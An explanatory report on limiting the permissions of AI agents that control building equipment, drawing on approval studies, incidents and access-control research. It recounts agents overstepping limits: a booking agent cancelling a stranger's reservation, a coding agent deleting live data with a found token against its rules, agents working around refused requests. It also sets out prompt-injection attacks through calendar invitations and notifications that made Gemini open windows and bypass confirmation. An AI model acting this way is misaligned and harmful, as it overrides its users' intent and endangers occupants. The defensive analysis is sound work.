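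When a person refuses an agent's request, the agent may reach the same result another way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, had refused several requests, and the agent carried on with another approach. The interviewee could no longer tell whether it was staying within the intended boundary. In the office, the manager might refuse to let the agent close the fresh-air damper on floor 6, and the agent might then slow the fan, leaving the people there with just as little fresh air. Her refusal therefore needs to cover any reduction in fresh air on floor 6, as well as the command to close the damper.

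### How often people approve bad requests

The most direct measurements come from everyday computer tasks, not buildings. Yan asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions. The third group first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

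Standing rules, which people set in advance, blocked less overreach than either alternative. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

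At four rules per person, the 140 rules came from 35 people, who faced 245 overreaching actions in total. About 60% of those actions therefore went ahead. The reported difference implies that roughly 40% went ahead even when people decided on every action separately, which is a high failure rate for a day with only 18 requests.

Yan's participants were not building operators, and their mistakes had no real consequences. A facilities manager who knows her building's equipment might do better, but she would also face far more requests, and some would be harder to judge than a request to delete an email.

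People with experience in the subject can still miss faults in an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a fault that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a fault that passed them. Participants readily noticed the faults that made the checks fail. They often missed the others while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault or misread the evidence when they had it.

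Many ventilation mistakes would be silent in this sense. If the agent closes a damper too far, no alarm sounds, and an operator who checks the BMS screen sees the damper in the position the agent commanded. She would have to look at the carbon dioxide level in the rooms some time later to discover that the command was a mistake.

A request for approval should also describe the effect of the change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files (some cases involved both). A building agent could easily make the same mistake by asking the manager to approve writing the value 10 to a point called "AHU3-OAD-CMD".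 A request to "cut the fresh air on floors 7 to 9 to a tenth until 6 a.m." describes an effect that the manager can judge.

Neubauer and colleagues warn that language models can give explanations of control decisions that are coherent, persuasive and wrong, and that non-experts find these hard to detect. A longer explanation from the agent is therefore not enough, and the approval request should also include readings directly from the sensors, so that the manager does not have to rely on the agent's description of them.

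### When approval is worth the interruption

There is still a good case for asking a person. The manager may know that the board meets on floor 9 at seven, or that a contractor is working inside an air duct, when the BMS has no record of either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) says human oversight can add context, preferences, expertise and the ability to adapt to unexpected events. Approval also records who accepted a change, which helps in an investigation, though legal responsibility is a separate matter. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action stopped most of the overreach.

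The objection is that these benefits disappear when there are too many requests. An agent that adjusts 40 fans every five minutes would produce 480 requests an hour. The manager could not think about each one, and most would be harmless, so he or she would soon learn to press "accept". One participant in the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues stopped checking ordinary AI tools after seeing them do a good job. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue and need not mean growing trust. The problem is worse at night, because a request at 3 a.m. either waits until morning or goes to somebody who has just woken up.

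It makes more sense to ask only about actions that are hard to undo or affect safety. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* already consider whether an action can be undone when they grant permission. For the energy agent in the invented office, the manager could sort the actions like this:

| Action | Can people undo it? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust an office temperature within a range the manager has set | Yes, usually within an hour or so | No approval, but a record of each change |
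| Slow the fans on an empty floor while keeping the minimum fresh air | Yes, if someone notices that people have returned | Notification with a right to stop |
| Introduce a new overnight schedule for the whole building | Yes, but staff may arrive to cold offices | Approval of the plan |
| Turn off the heating during a frost | Not if pipes freeze and burst | Approval of each action |
| Shut down cooling for a server room | Not if equipment overheats | Approval of each action |
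| Reduce fresh air below the minimum while people are present | No, they have already breathed the air | Never |
| Silence alarms, change smoke-control fans or unlock doors | Perhaps not in time | Never, since saving energy does not require it |

The manager has to do this sorting herself, or with an engineer, before the agent starts. If the agent decides which of its own actions are serious, then when it misjudges an action it will probably also misjudge whether to ask. She should also avoid putting everything under "ask". Yan's participants did that with most of their rules, and had to make nearly all the difficult decisions in the middle of the day. Marking rows "never" or "no approval" lets her make those decisions in advance.

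Small changes can add up to a large one. An agent that may lower a temperature by half a degree without asking could do it ten times in a night. The first row therefore sets a temperature range rather than a maximum step size. The range needs to suit the most sensitive room the setting affects, and the manager should revise it when a tenant moves or a storeroom changes use.

If an action needs approval and nobody responds, the agent should not take it. For example, if an agent asks to turn off the heating at 3 a.m. and gets no answer, the heating stays on. This wastes some energy, but does much less harm than a burst pipe. Sometimes waiting is dangerous, such as when a heating coil is about to freeze. The building's ordinary frost protection should handle this automatically, as it did before the agent was installed, because a safety measure that depends on someone answering a phone will sometimes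 fail.

With only a few requests a week, the manager has time to read them, but she may still miss a bad one. She can test this by having a colleague occasionally submit a request she should refuse, with the connection to the equipment switched off. If she approves it, the request may need clearer wording, or the action may belong under "never".

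## How do agents come to act outside their assignment?

An agent may take a step that nobody wanted while pursuing its own goal, or it may follow an instruction that an outsider has planted. Two cases from April 2026, at a gym's booking service and a small software company, illustrate the first. They are only indirect evidence about buildings, because neither agent acted on a door, a lift or a fan. The evidence for the second is more direct, because researchers got a Google assistant to open the windows and start the boiler in a flat.

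Overreach by a software agent in a working building could easily go unnoticed. An engineer who finds a damper in the wrong position will probably suspect the motor before the software. If Neubauer and colleagues are right that language models have rarely been used in buildings outside the laboratory, such agents have also had few chances to overreach.

### The gym booking in Melbourne

Andrew Bird, who works in the AI industry in Melbourne, wanted a place in a pilates class that was often full, so he asked an AI agent to get him one. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. According to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, Bird had already used the software to manage his email and calendar and to book restaurants. The incident happened in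 April but became widely known only in August, when ABC News in Australia reported it.

The agent first told Bird that it had found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, raised the idea of moving up. The agent then cancelled the reservation of the person in first place. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026) quotes the agent telling Bird afterwards that it had "tested this" on that person and that Bird had moved from fourth to third.

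Accounts differ on what Bird asked for. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, he asked the agent to move him up the list. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) quotes ABC's version, in which he asked if this was possible. He did not ask the agent to remove anyone in either version. A receptionist asked the same question would probably have told him that three people were ahead of him. If ABC's wording is right, the agent changed something when Bird had only asked for information.

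The agent's assignment was to get Bird into classes. His account presumably gave it permission to manage his own bookings, and no member would expect to be allowed to cancel someone else's. But the gym's server accepted a cancellation without checking that the sender had made the booking. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* adds that the underlying system did not enforce the limits that members saw on the website. Cynerio found a similar weakness in the hospital robots' server, and the closest match in the invented office is the basement door.

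Bird told the agent to undo the cancellation, but it replied that it could not add back the stranger it had removed. According to IBTimes UK, that member would have had to rejoin at the end of the list. Bird then had the agent write a report about the flaw.

The story rests on Bird's own account. He declined to speak to the BBC and deleted his blog post about it without explaining why. Neither Anthropic nor the developer of the booking software answered Engadget's questions. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security authority, discusses the case but cites ABC's report rather than an investigation of its own. Engadget suspects that some stories of this kind are a form of marketing, because an agent that goes too far seems powerful. Bird's account is still plausible because the flaw it describes is ordinary, as the hospital robots' server showed.

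### The PocketOS deletion

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a more damaging case from late April. A coding agent called Cursor was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. It was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where programmers try out changes. Within about nine seconds, the agent ran into a problem with a credential, found a token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database, meaning the live data, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

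The agent was assigned to work only in the staging environment, and PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. The token, however, allowed anyone who presented it to delete production data. Brinsa argues that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been given. That description is generous, because nobody had given the agent the token. The deletion falls between the two rows of the table for the invented office, because the token permitted it but nobody had granted that permission to this agent for this job.

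The cloud platform deleted live data without requiring confirmation. A confirmation step could have prevented the loss, as could limiting the token to its intended work. Nine seconds would have been too little time to notify someone and let them stop the deletion. The deletion was also hard to undo because the backups were lost too.

Afterwards the agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated, and most headlines described an AI gone rogue. The confession is weak evidence about the cause because, as Neubauer and colleagues warn, explanations can be persuasive but wrong. The rules themselves are the best evidence that PocketOS had set limits. Brinsa's article is a second-hand source for the details, since it is a consultant's commentary arguing a case about corporate responsibility.

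### From a booking system to a building

The PocketOS case has the clearest parallel in a building. Suppose the facilities manager gives the energy agent a folder of old maintenance documents to help it identify badly named points in the building management system. In one of them, an installer wrote down the password for the door controllers. The agent can now access the doors, although its own account still covers only ventilation. To prevent this, the manager would have to search the documents for passwords before sharing them and change any she found.

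The gym case shows the risk of equipment that relies on the sender to send only permitted commands, as the Tampines lift does for every floor on its list. An agent that tries out commands could discover this, just as Bird's agent discovered the missing check on cancellations.

Bird's agent called the cancellation a test, and tests can also cause problems in buildings. The surest way for a program to find out whether it can unlock a door is to unlock it, which leaves the door open. An engineer can test a fire door or a ventilation fan at a quiet hour and warn the people nearby, but an agent may test equipment as a step towards something else, when nobody has asked for a test or knows that one is happening.

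Some building controls, like the waiting list, let an agent do something it cannot undo. For example, a program that causes one of the Tampines lift's timeouts cannot reverse it, because only a person can restart the controller. An owner can look for these cases by checking, for each command an agent may send, whether the agent can also send the opposite command and whether the equipment will carry it out.

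The comparison is limited because neither the gym nor PocketOS had anything like a building's interlocks. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and both incidents happened in the same month, so they are closer to two observations of one model than to independent evidence about agents in general. Developers have also released newer models since.

The cases also cannot show how often agents overreach, because people report the booking that went wrong and not the thousands that went well. The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026) places the gym incident in a series with one from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during a security evaluation. These incidents show that the problem is not confined to one product. Estimating a rate for buildings would require counting overreach across a known number of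 ordinary working days.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In both of those cases, the agent's legitimate user gave the instructions. Prompt injection lets someone else give them. A language model receives both its user's request and the material it fetches as text, and it has no reliable way to distinguish instructions from information. An outsider who plants an instruction in an email, web page or calendar entry may therefore be able to use everything the agent controls without needing any passwords.

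In 1988, the computer scientist Norm Hardy named this kind of problem the confused deputy. The deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. In the invented office, a visitor plants a sentence in a repair request that leads the software agent, the deputy, to switch off the lights on floor 9. The building management system checks the agent's credential, which is valid, and carries out the command.

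A stronger password would not help, because the agent itself sends the command. The system's log would also attribute the command to the agent, not the visitor. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read shortly before it acted, and a building management system doesn't keep one.

The gym's server was also a confused deputy. It had authority over everyone's bookings and used it for a member who should have controlled only his own. A programmer can fix the server by adding one comparison between two names, but nobody has found an equally simple fix for a language model that mistakes information for an instruction.

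### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated such attacks on assistants that run on Gemini, Google's language model. These assistants can read a user's email and calendar and operate smart home devices. Using only their own accounts, the researchers sent a calendar invitation with text planted in its title. The person playing the victim later asked the assistant about upcoming meetings, and it read the title. When that person thanked it, the assistant opened the flat's windows. Other invitations led it to start the boiler and turn on the lights.

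An attacker would have needed only the victim's email address and a calendar that accepted the invitation. Some calendar settings accept invitations only from known senders, but the researchers expect most people to keep the default. They also point out that a former friend or a spouse would count as a known sender.

Google had already divided the work in a way that should have made this harder. One component reads the calendar, another operates the home devices, and neither can start the other. A central model plans the work and calls each component. But the central model also receives whatever the calendar component returns, so the planted text reached the one part of the system that could send commands to the home devices, without the calendar component needing permission to control the windows.

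The study describes 14 scenarios, three of which affect equipment in the home. The others include deleting calendar events, revealing the user's location and streaming video of the user. The researchers relied on someone else's earlier demonstration for one scenario, planting false information in the assistant's long-term memory.

They rated each scenario by combining its impact with its likelihood. Four were critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the 14, or 71%, were therefore high or above, although the paper gives the share as 73%.

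The researchers rated opening the windows as critical, and starting the boiler and turning on the lights as high. Opening the windows got the top rating for privacy reasons, because somebody could photograph the resident through them. They also judged the risk of burglary severe, but that risk alone would have led to a rating of very high. They considered all three actions easy to reverse, although closing a window would not undo the harm if a burglar had already entered.

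The likelihood scores measure how easy an attack is, for example whether it takes only an ordinary laptop and less than a day of preparation. They do not estimate how often such attacks happen. The impact scores are for a private home and could be higher or lower for an office. A boiler in a large building affects many more people, but it is more likely to have an operator and safety controls that work without the assistant. An owner would have to rate the building's own equipment.

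An energy agent in an office has a good reason to read calendar invitations, because they show which meeting rooms will be full. Anyone who can invite a room to a meeting could then send text to the agent that controls the room's air. The study tested only Gemini, so it does not show that the same attack would work on any particular building product. A buyer can ask the vendor whether text from outsiders can reach the part of the product that issues commands.

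### Google's fixes and a second attack

The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop defences. In its statement in the paper, Google calls the techniques theoretical, although the researchers had recorded videos of them working. Google began requiring users to confirm a wider range of sensitive actions, including controlling devices. It also made its handling of web links stricter and improved its software for detecting planted instructions. Google says it tested the new defences extensively and deployed them to all users before the findings became public.

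Nassi and colleagues then estimated how much risk would remain if an assistant had a full set of defences like those they recommend. The risk fell to medium for opening the windows and to low for the boiler and lights. They assumed that an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation.

The lower ratings have almost no margin. The researchers average six scores to get the likelihood. With their new assumptions the average is about 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". If one of the six scores were a point higher, for instance because the preparation took weeks instead of months, the attack would be "moderately likely" on their scale and the rating for the windows would go back up to high.

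In June 2026 a second attack showed that the repaired assistant was still vulnerable. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that a SafeBreach Labs team led by Yair got past Google's newer defences, this time with text planted in notifications from ordinary messaging apps. According to Kaspersky's *Attacks on Gemini*, the attack could again trigger smart-home commands. Google has since fixed these flaws too.

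The second attack also got around the user's confirmation. The user heard a harmless question and answered yes, but the assistant's security check counted the answer as approval of a hidden command. Unlike the people in Yan's experiment, this user had no chance to judge the real request. In a building, the program enforcing the approval should therefore display the exact command it is holding for approval, because if the agent writes the approval message, planted text can influence what the operator sees.

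Google does not expect to fix indirect prompt injection permanently. Gavish (2026), writing for the company's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google retrains its detection software on new attacks and keeps simpler defences that it can change quickly, including user confirmation and limits on how an assistant may combine tools. Kaspersky, which sells security software, describes a broad consensus among AI researchers that no reliable fix exists.

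Kaspersky also points out that a hijacked agent can do whatever its user has authorised it to do. This makes the agent's permissions the most dependable limit on the damage. If the assistant in the flat had been able to read the temperature but not open the windows, the invitation could not have been used to open them.

### Missing limits or misaligned behaviour

Someone who plants an instruction that makes an agent overreach has clearly started the problem. But when an agent overreaches while pursuing its own goal, people disagree about whether the agent or the limits placed on it are at fault.

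Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, takes the second view. Brinsa reports that Ferguson objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" at an event in September 2026. Ferguson said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Brinsa broadly agrees, and argues that an agent's power comes from the people who choose the model, connect it to tools and issue its credentials.

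Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their instructions did not explicitly outline, and that people are giving them more ability to act online. But nobody can list every step in advance, and an agent that took only listed steps would be of little use. The cleaning robot's instructions, for example, don't mention its detour around a chair. Few people requesting a gym class would think to add that the agent must not hack anything or remove other members. Engadget makes a similar objection, asking whether Bird was supposed to specify this.

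The other explanation is misalignment, where an agent's behaviour does not match what people want from it. Axios explains that an AI trained to pursue a goal does not automatically acquire human judgement about acceptable means. ASD links the gym case to misalignment and to "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with the user's intention. The same notice lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the risk factors, so ASD treats the two explanations as compatible.

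Missing limits seem to explain much of the gym case. Nobody had told the agent to leave other members alone, though most people would not need to be told, and the server did not stop it. PocketOS is harder to explain this way because the company had stated its limits but had no technical barrier to enforce them. Ferguson's description of systems that did as they were told does not fit an agent that broke its written rules, and Brinsa acknowledges that PocketOS complicates the explanation.

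Anthropic's account of its own incidents suggests that an agent's behaviour matters as well as its access. According to The Indian Express, the company's Claude models got into the systems of real organisations on three occasions during security tests. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left those systems accessible, and stressed that the models had not deliberately tried to escape. But its latest model stopped attacking once it worked out that it was on the open internet, while an older one sometimes continued after seeing evidence that the targets were real. The configuration error explains how the models got in, but not why they responded differently. Three incidents reported by the models' own developer are not enough to measure that difference.

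### What each explanation predicts about tighter permissions

Both explanations favour tighter permissions, but they lead to different expectations of what will happen next. For the energy agent in the invented office, the predictions would be roughly these:

| What the manager does | If missing limits are the whole cause | If the agent's behaviour is also a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the limits into the agent's instructions | Overreach mostly stops | The agent may still break the rules |
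| Removes a permission that the agent has misused | The agent reports that it cannot meet its target, or meets it within its assignment | The agent looks for another way to the same result |
| Reads the list of refused requests a month later | Few entries, mostly from the first days | New kinds of request keep appearing |
| Replaces the model and keeps the permissions as they are | Little changes | Overreach may become rarer or more common |

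The evidence leans towards the right-hand column, but it is limited and comes from other computer systems. The PocketOS case is relevant to the first row, because written rules did not prevent the deletion. For the second row, *Let the Agent Do It?* includes a software practitioner whose agent worked around refusals, and Axios reports dozens of breaches in which agents that met a barrier kept searching for a way through. Anthropic's two models are relevant to the last row.

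Permissions are still just as useful, because an agent that keeps looking for another way can succeed only if there is one. The token at PocketOS would have been harmless if it could not delete live data. But an owner has more to check if the agent's behaviour is part of the problem, and not just missing limits. The manager would then have to remove the one permission that the agent misused and also check what else it could use to get the same result, including passwords in old documents and equipment that accepts commands from anyone.

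Somebody else may also control the permissions that matter. Bird could have kept his agent away from the gym's website, but he could not have added the missing check to the gym's server. Similarly, a tenant can restrict the agent she uses to send requests to the landlord's lift, but only the landlord can make the lift reject a request for the wrong floor.

The manager can tell which column describes her agent if the building management system records refused requests as well as completed ones. If the agent responds to a refusal by reporting that it will miss its energy target, the limit has worked as she intended. If the log shows that it tried other equipment and then an engineer's old password, she should disconnect it until she knows what else it can reach.

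## How can least privilege be applied when an agent's actions are not known in advance?

Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege in 1975 for programs with fixed code, from which an engineer can work out the permissions a job needs. An agent built on a language model has no such code. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a phone app. An app does a limited set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an outsider can check that list against the code. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, and it works out new steps each time.

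In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a website where programmers keep track of their work. On that site, the agent needs only to open the issue's page and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the agent no longer needs the comment box. Clearing the agent's memory before working out its permissions again would be safest, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If it keeps its memory, text that an outsider planted on the page could influence the new permissions.

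The manager of the invented 12-storey office has the same problem when she asks the energy agent to keep floor 9 comfortable for an evening event. The agent may need to run the floor 9 fans until eleven, and perhaps use more cooling water. The engineer who installed the agent in March could not have listed these needs in advance. An owner can decide at installation which equipment the agent may ever use, but the permissions for one evening cannot be set until somebody knows what the evening involves.

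### Roles, conditions and short-lived credentials

Many companies grant permissions through roles. A role is a named set of permissions for one job, such as "ventilation operator". With that role, the energy agent could not unlock a door even if a planted instruction told it to, and an auditor could read everything the role permits in one list. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, treat roles as a lasting outer limit on what an agent may do. But a role has to cover every task in the job, so an agent whose task today concerns only floor 6 can still change settings on floor 11.

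A permission can also depend on conditions, such as the time or whether a fire alarm is active. Security engineers call this attribute-based access control. The building management system (BMS) might let the agent slow the fan on floor 6 only while the floor is empty, so that it can do this at midnight but not at noon, when it would be harmful. But this relies on the occupancy sensor, and a sensor that detects movement may report an empty room when people are sitting still. The agent also must not be able to write any value that its permissions depend on, because it could then give itself permission, for example by marking floor 6 as empty.

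A short-lived credential covers one task and then expires. For the evening event, a server could issue the agent a token that works for the floor 9 fans until eleven. This resembles what Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object named on it. Expiry makes an old token in a forgotten file useless, and it might have saved the database at PocketOS. But it doesn't prevent misuse while the token is valid, and the PocketOS agent needed only nine seconds. The token also has to be narrow, so someone still has to work out what the task needs.

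Del Rosario and colleagues go further and give an agent only the tool for its current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the agent cannot reach the email program while it is calculating. In the office, an agent still reading sensors would have no permission to write anything. The agent also makes its plan before it reads any outside text, so planted text cannot add a step.

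Planted text can still corrupt the data that a planned step uses. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, demonstrated this in a smart-home test with CaMeL, a system that fixes an agent's plan in advance. A homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The agent correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but an attacker had added text with a different ID, so the agent gave the attacker access instead. Restricting the agent to the right tool at the right step did not prevent this, but a check that accepted only family members' IDs would have.

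### Combining the limits of the user, the task and the building

An agent that works for several people may have wider permissions than some of them, which is how a confused deputy arises. To prevent this, an owner can let the agent take an action only if its user may take it, its task needs it and the building's policy allows it. In symbols:

A = U ∩ T ∩ B

A is the set of actions the agent may take, U is the set its user may take, T is the set the task needs, and B is the set the building's policy allows. The symbol ∩ means only the actions that the sets have in common.

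Suppose the receptionist at a law firm on floor 9 is allowed to adjust the temperature in the firm's rooms. If she asks the energy agent to warm floor 8, the BMS rejects the request because floor 8 is not in U, even though the agent could do so for the facilities manager. If she asks for a warmer meeting room, T limits the agent to that room and B might limit the temperature to 24 degrees. The same rule applies to robots. A guard may go anywhere in the building, but a robot carrying a parcel to floor 4 for him needs access only to floor 4 and the route there, and the building's policy may keep robots out of the basement regardless of who sends them.

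The check has to happen each time a command arrives, because the sets change. When the law firm moves out, U becomes empty for its receptionist and the agent can do nothing more on her behalf. When a job runs on a schedule without anybody asking, U should come from the person who assigned it, so that somebody has to reassign the job when that person leaves the company.

The BMS already holds U in its account records, and an owner can write B as a list. T is harder to determine, for the reason Christodorescu and colleagues give. The rule also covers only permissions, so it does not protect a basement door that opens for any command, or equipment that the agent influences indirectly through a control loop.

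### How much access does the energy agent need?

Suppose the agent's BMS account can write to 2,000 points at any hour. An engineer finds that the ventilation task needs five points on each of the 12 floors, from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays, which is 60 points for 60 hours a week. The task doesn't need write access to the other 1,940 points, 97% of the total.

The engineer can also account for the excess hours by multiplying points by hours. One point-hour is permission to write one point for one hour.

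| Grant | Points | Hours per week | Point-hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present account | 2,000 | 168 | 336,000 |
| Shorter hours only | 2,000 | 60 | 120,000 |
| Fewer points only | 60 | 168 | 10,080 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |

The present account is about 93 times as large as it needs to be (336,000 / 3,600). Shortening the list of points would on its own remove 97% of the total, compared with 64% for shortening the hours, so an engineer with time for only one should start with the list. Limiting the hours still matters, because fewer people are around to notice a mistake at night and at weekends.

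Point-hours are a crude measure because they give a smoke-control fan the same weight as the temperature of a meeting room. The engineer should therefore remove the dangerous points first, even if there are only a few. Point-hours also leave out read access. The agent may have to read hundreds of points to do its job, and some of these could reveal that a person is alone on a floor.

When the agent's hours end at seven, it can no longer write to the BMS, but anything it wrote at 6:59 stays in force all night. The BMS should therefore return to its normal schedule when the agent's hours end, unless the manager has approved a different one.

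### Limits on values and on the speed of change

For each of the 60 points, the engineer should also set a range of values and a maximum rate of change. A fan might run between 40% and 100% of full speed and change by at most 10 percentage points every ten minutes. Going from full speed to the minimum would then take most of an hour, so people and carbon dioxide sensors would have time to register the change before it is complete.

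The agent can still do harm without breaking any of these limits. It could:

- set all 12 floors to the minimum on the day of a conference
- speed a fan up and down from morning to evening until the motor wears out
- run every fan at full speed for a week and waste more energy than it was supposed to save
- slow the fan on the canteen's floor and speed up the one above, drawing kitchen smells upstairs.

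Each command would pass on its own. The engineer can add limits on combinations, such as no more than three floors at the minimum at once or no more than 20 changes per fan in a day. These help with problems somebody has thought of. For the rest, the manager has to compare the results, such as the air quality on each floor, with what she wanted.

### SEAgent: rules based on labels

Computer scientists have begun to build access control for agents. Their tests mostly use office software and simulated tools, so the results are indirect evidence of how well it would work in buildings.

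Ji and colleagues built SEAgent, a mandatory access control system in which an administrator sets rules that the agents cannot change. They count any action beyond the minimum that a user's request needs as "privilege escalation", which is close to what overreach means here. They acknowledge that this minimum is usually unknown in advance, so SEAgent blocks risky routes, such as one from an unchecked web page to a door lock, instead of trying to work out the minimum.

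An administrator first labels every tool an agent can call. The right-hand column shows how an engineer might label the command that moves a fresh-air damper.

| Label | Possible values | Damper command |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external or physical | Physical |
| Type of action | Read, write or execute | Write |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate or high | Moderate |
| Reliability of its output | Trusted or unfiltered | Trusted |
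| Privacy of its output | General or personal | General |

"Physical" covers hardware and connected devices, including door locks. "High" sensitivity means the action could cause irreversible harm or financial loss, or endanger someone. Agents and document databases also get labels that show whether the administrator trusts them.

While an agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of where information has travelled, for example from the user to an agent and then to a tool. When the agent calls another tool, SEAgent checks the route against its rules, starting with the most specific. It follows the first rule that matches and allows the call, denies it or asks the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

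One of SEAgent's rules denies any route from an external source with unfiltered output to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another stops untrusted agents from using any tool above low sensitivity, either directly or through a trusted agent. Ji and colleagues tried this second rule on a household with a smart-lock agent and a search agent from an unknown developer. The search agent had hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before every web search. The smart-lock agent complied when SEAgent was absent, but when SEAgent was present, it applied the rule and blocked the call to the lock. This was a case study because no large test for attacks between agents existed.

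To test defences against planted instructions, Ji and colleagues used two standard collections of simulated attacks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. They compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. It includes only the InjecAgent attacks that aim at physical harm, because these are the most relevant to buildings.

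| Attacks | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm, instruction in a tool's output | 21.76% | 0% | 0% |
| Physical harm, instruction in a document database | 80.00% | 4.71% or 54.55% | 0% |
| AgentDojo (banking, messaging, travel and office work) | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |

IsolateGPT's higher figure is for planted text that reached its central planner. The 80% in the same row should worry anyone who gives an energy agent a folder of maintenance documents, because the agent would search that folder in much the same way.

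The zeros reported for SEAgent depend on correct labels. For these tests, a language model drafted the labels and people corrected them. A building with 2,000 points would need the same work, repeated whenever a contractor added equipment. A new point without a label might match none of the rules, and SEAgent would then allow the agent to write to it.

Ji and colleagues also measured how often the agent made the correct tool calls in ordinary tasks, to check whether it could still do its job under SEAgent. In one version of the test, scores with SEAgent were higher than without protection for tasks with one tool (74.73% against 70.33%) and with three or more (67.91% against 63.43%), but lower for tasks with two (71.34% against 79.27%). SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In a second version, which included SEAgent's memory component, the average fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. Ji and colleagues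 call this difference modest, but the score for two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%. They also report good results with teams of agents planning travel and mortgages, but the rules were switched off, so those tests did not measure whether the rules interfere with the agents' work.

In both wrongly blocked tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. This would unblock both tasks, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then plant instructions there.

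The first rule would constantly block the energy agent, which reads a weather forecast from the internet and then moves a damper. The engineer could label the weather service as trusted or, more safely, put a small ordinary program between the service and the agent that passes on only a temperature and a wind speed, so that no text reaches the agent.

SEAgent also assumes that agents exceed their scope only when an attacker prompts them. The gym booking and the PocketOS deletion do not fit this assumption. If the tool that read the file containing PocketOS's token had the label "local", the rule about external sources would not have applied, and SEAgent would probably have allowed the deletion.

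### Policies for each task

Other systems try to predict what a task needs. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy when the user's request arrives. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the values it may use with them, and Progent blocks everything else. This default is the opposite of SEAgent's and suits a building better, because the agent cannot operate a newly installed valve until somebody permits it.

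An agent often discovers what it needs only as it works, so the model may propose changes to the policy. Progent applies a change automatically if the new policy would allow no calls that the old one did not. Any other change needs approval. Progent compares the policies with a solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, so planted text cannot change the result.

Suppose the policy for floor 6 allows fan speeds from 40% to 100%. Narrowing the range to 50% to 100% would take effect at once, but widening it to 30% to 100% would need approval. A policy that raised the minimum on floor 6 but added a single point on floor 7 would also need approval, because any new permission counts as an expansion, even if the others shrink. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore only get smaller.

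Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, compared with 1.0% when it was active. For Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent remained about as good at its ordinary tasks. These results assume a careless user who approves every expansion. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the share to 2.5%, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed that policy and every expansion. Only 6% of the policy changes were expansions, so people would have few requests to review. This is encouraging given the poor results of approving every action separately, although people may not examine rare requests any better.

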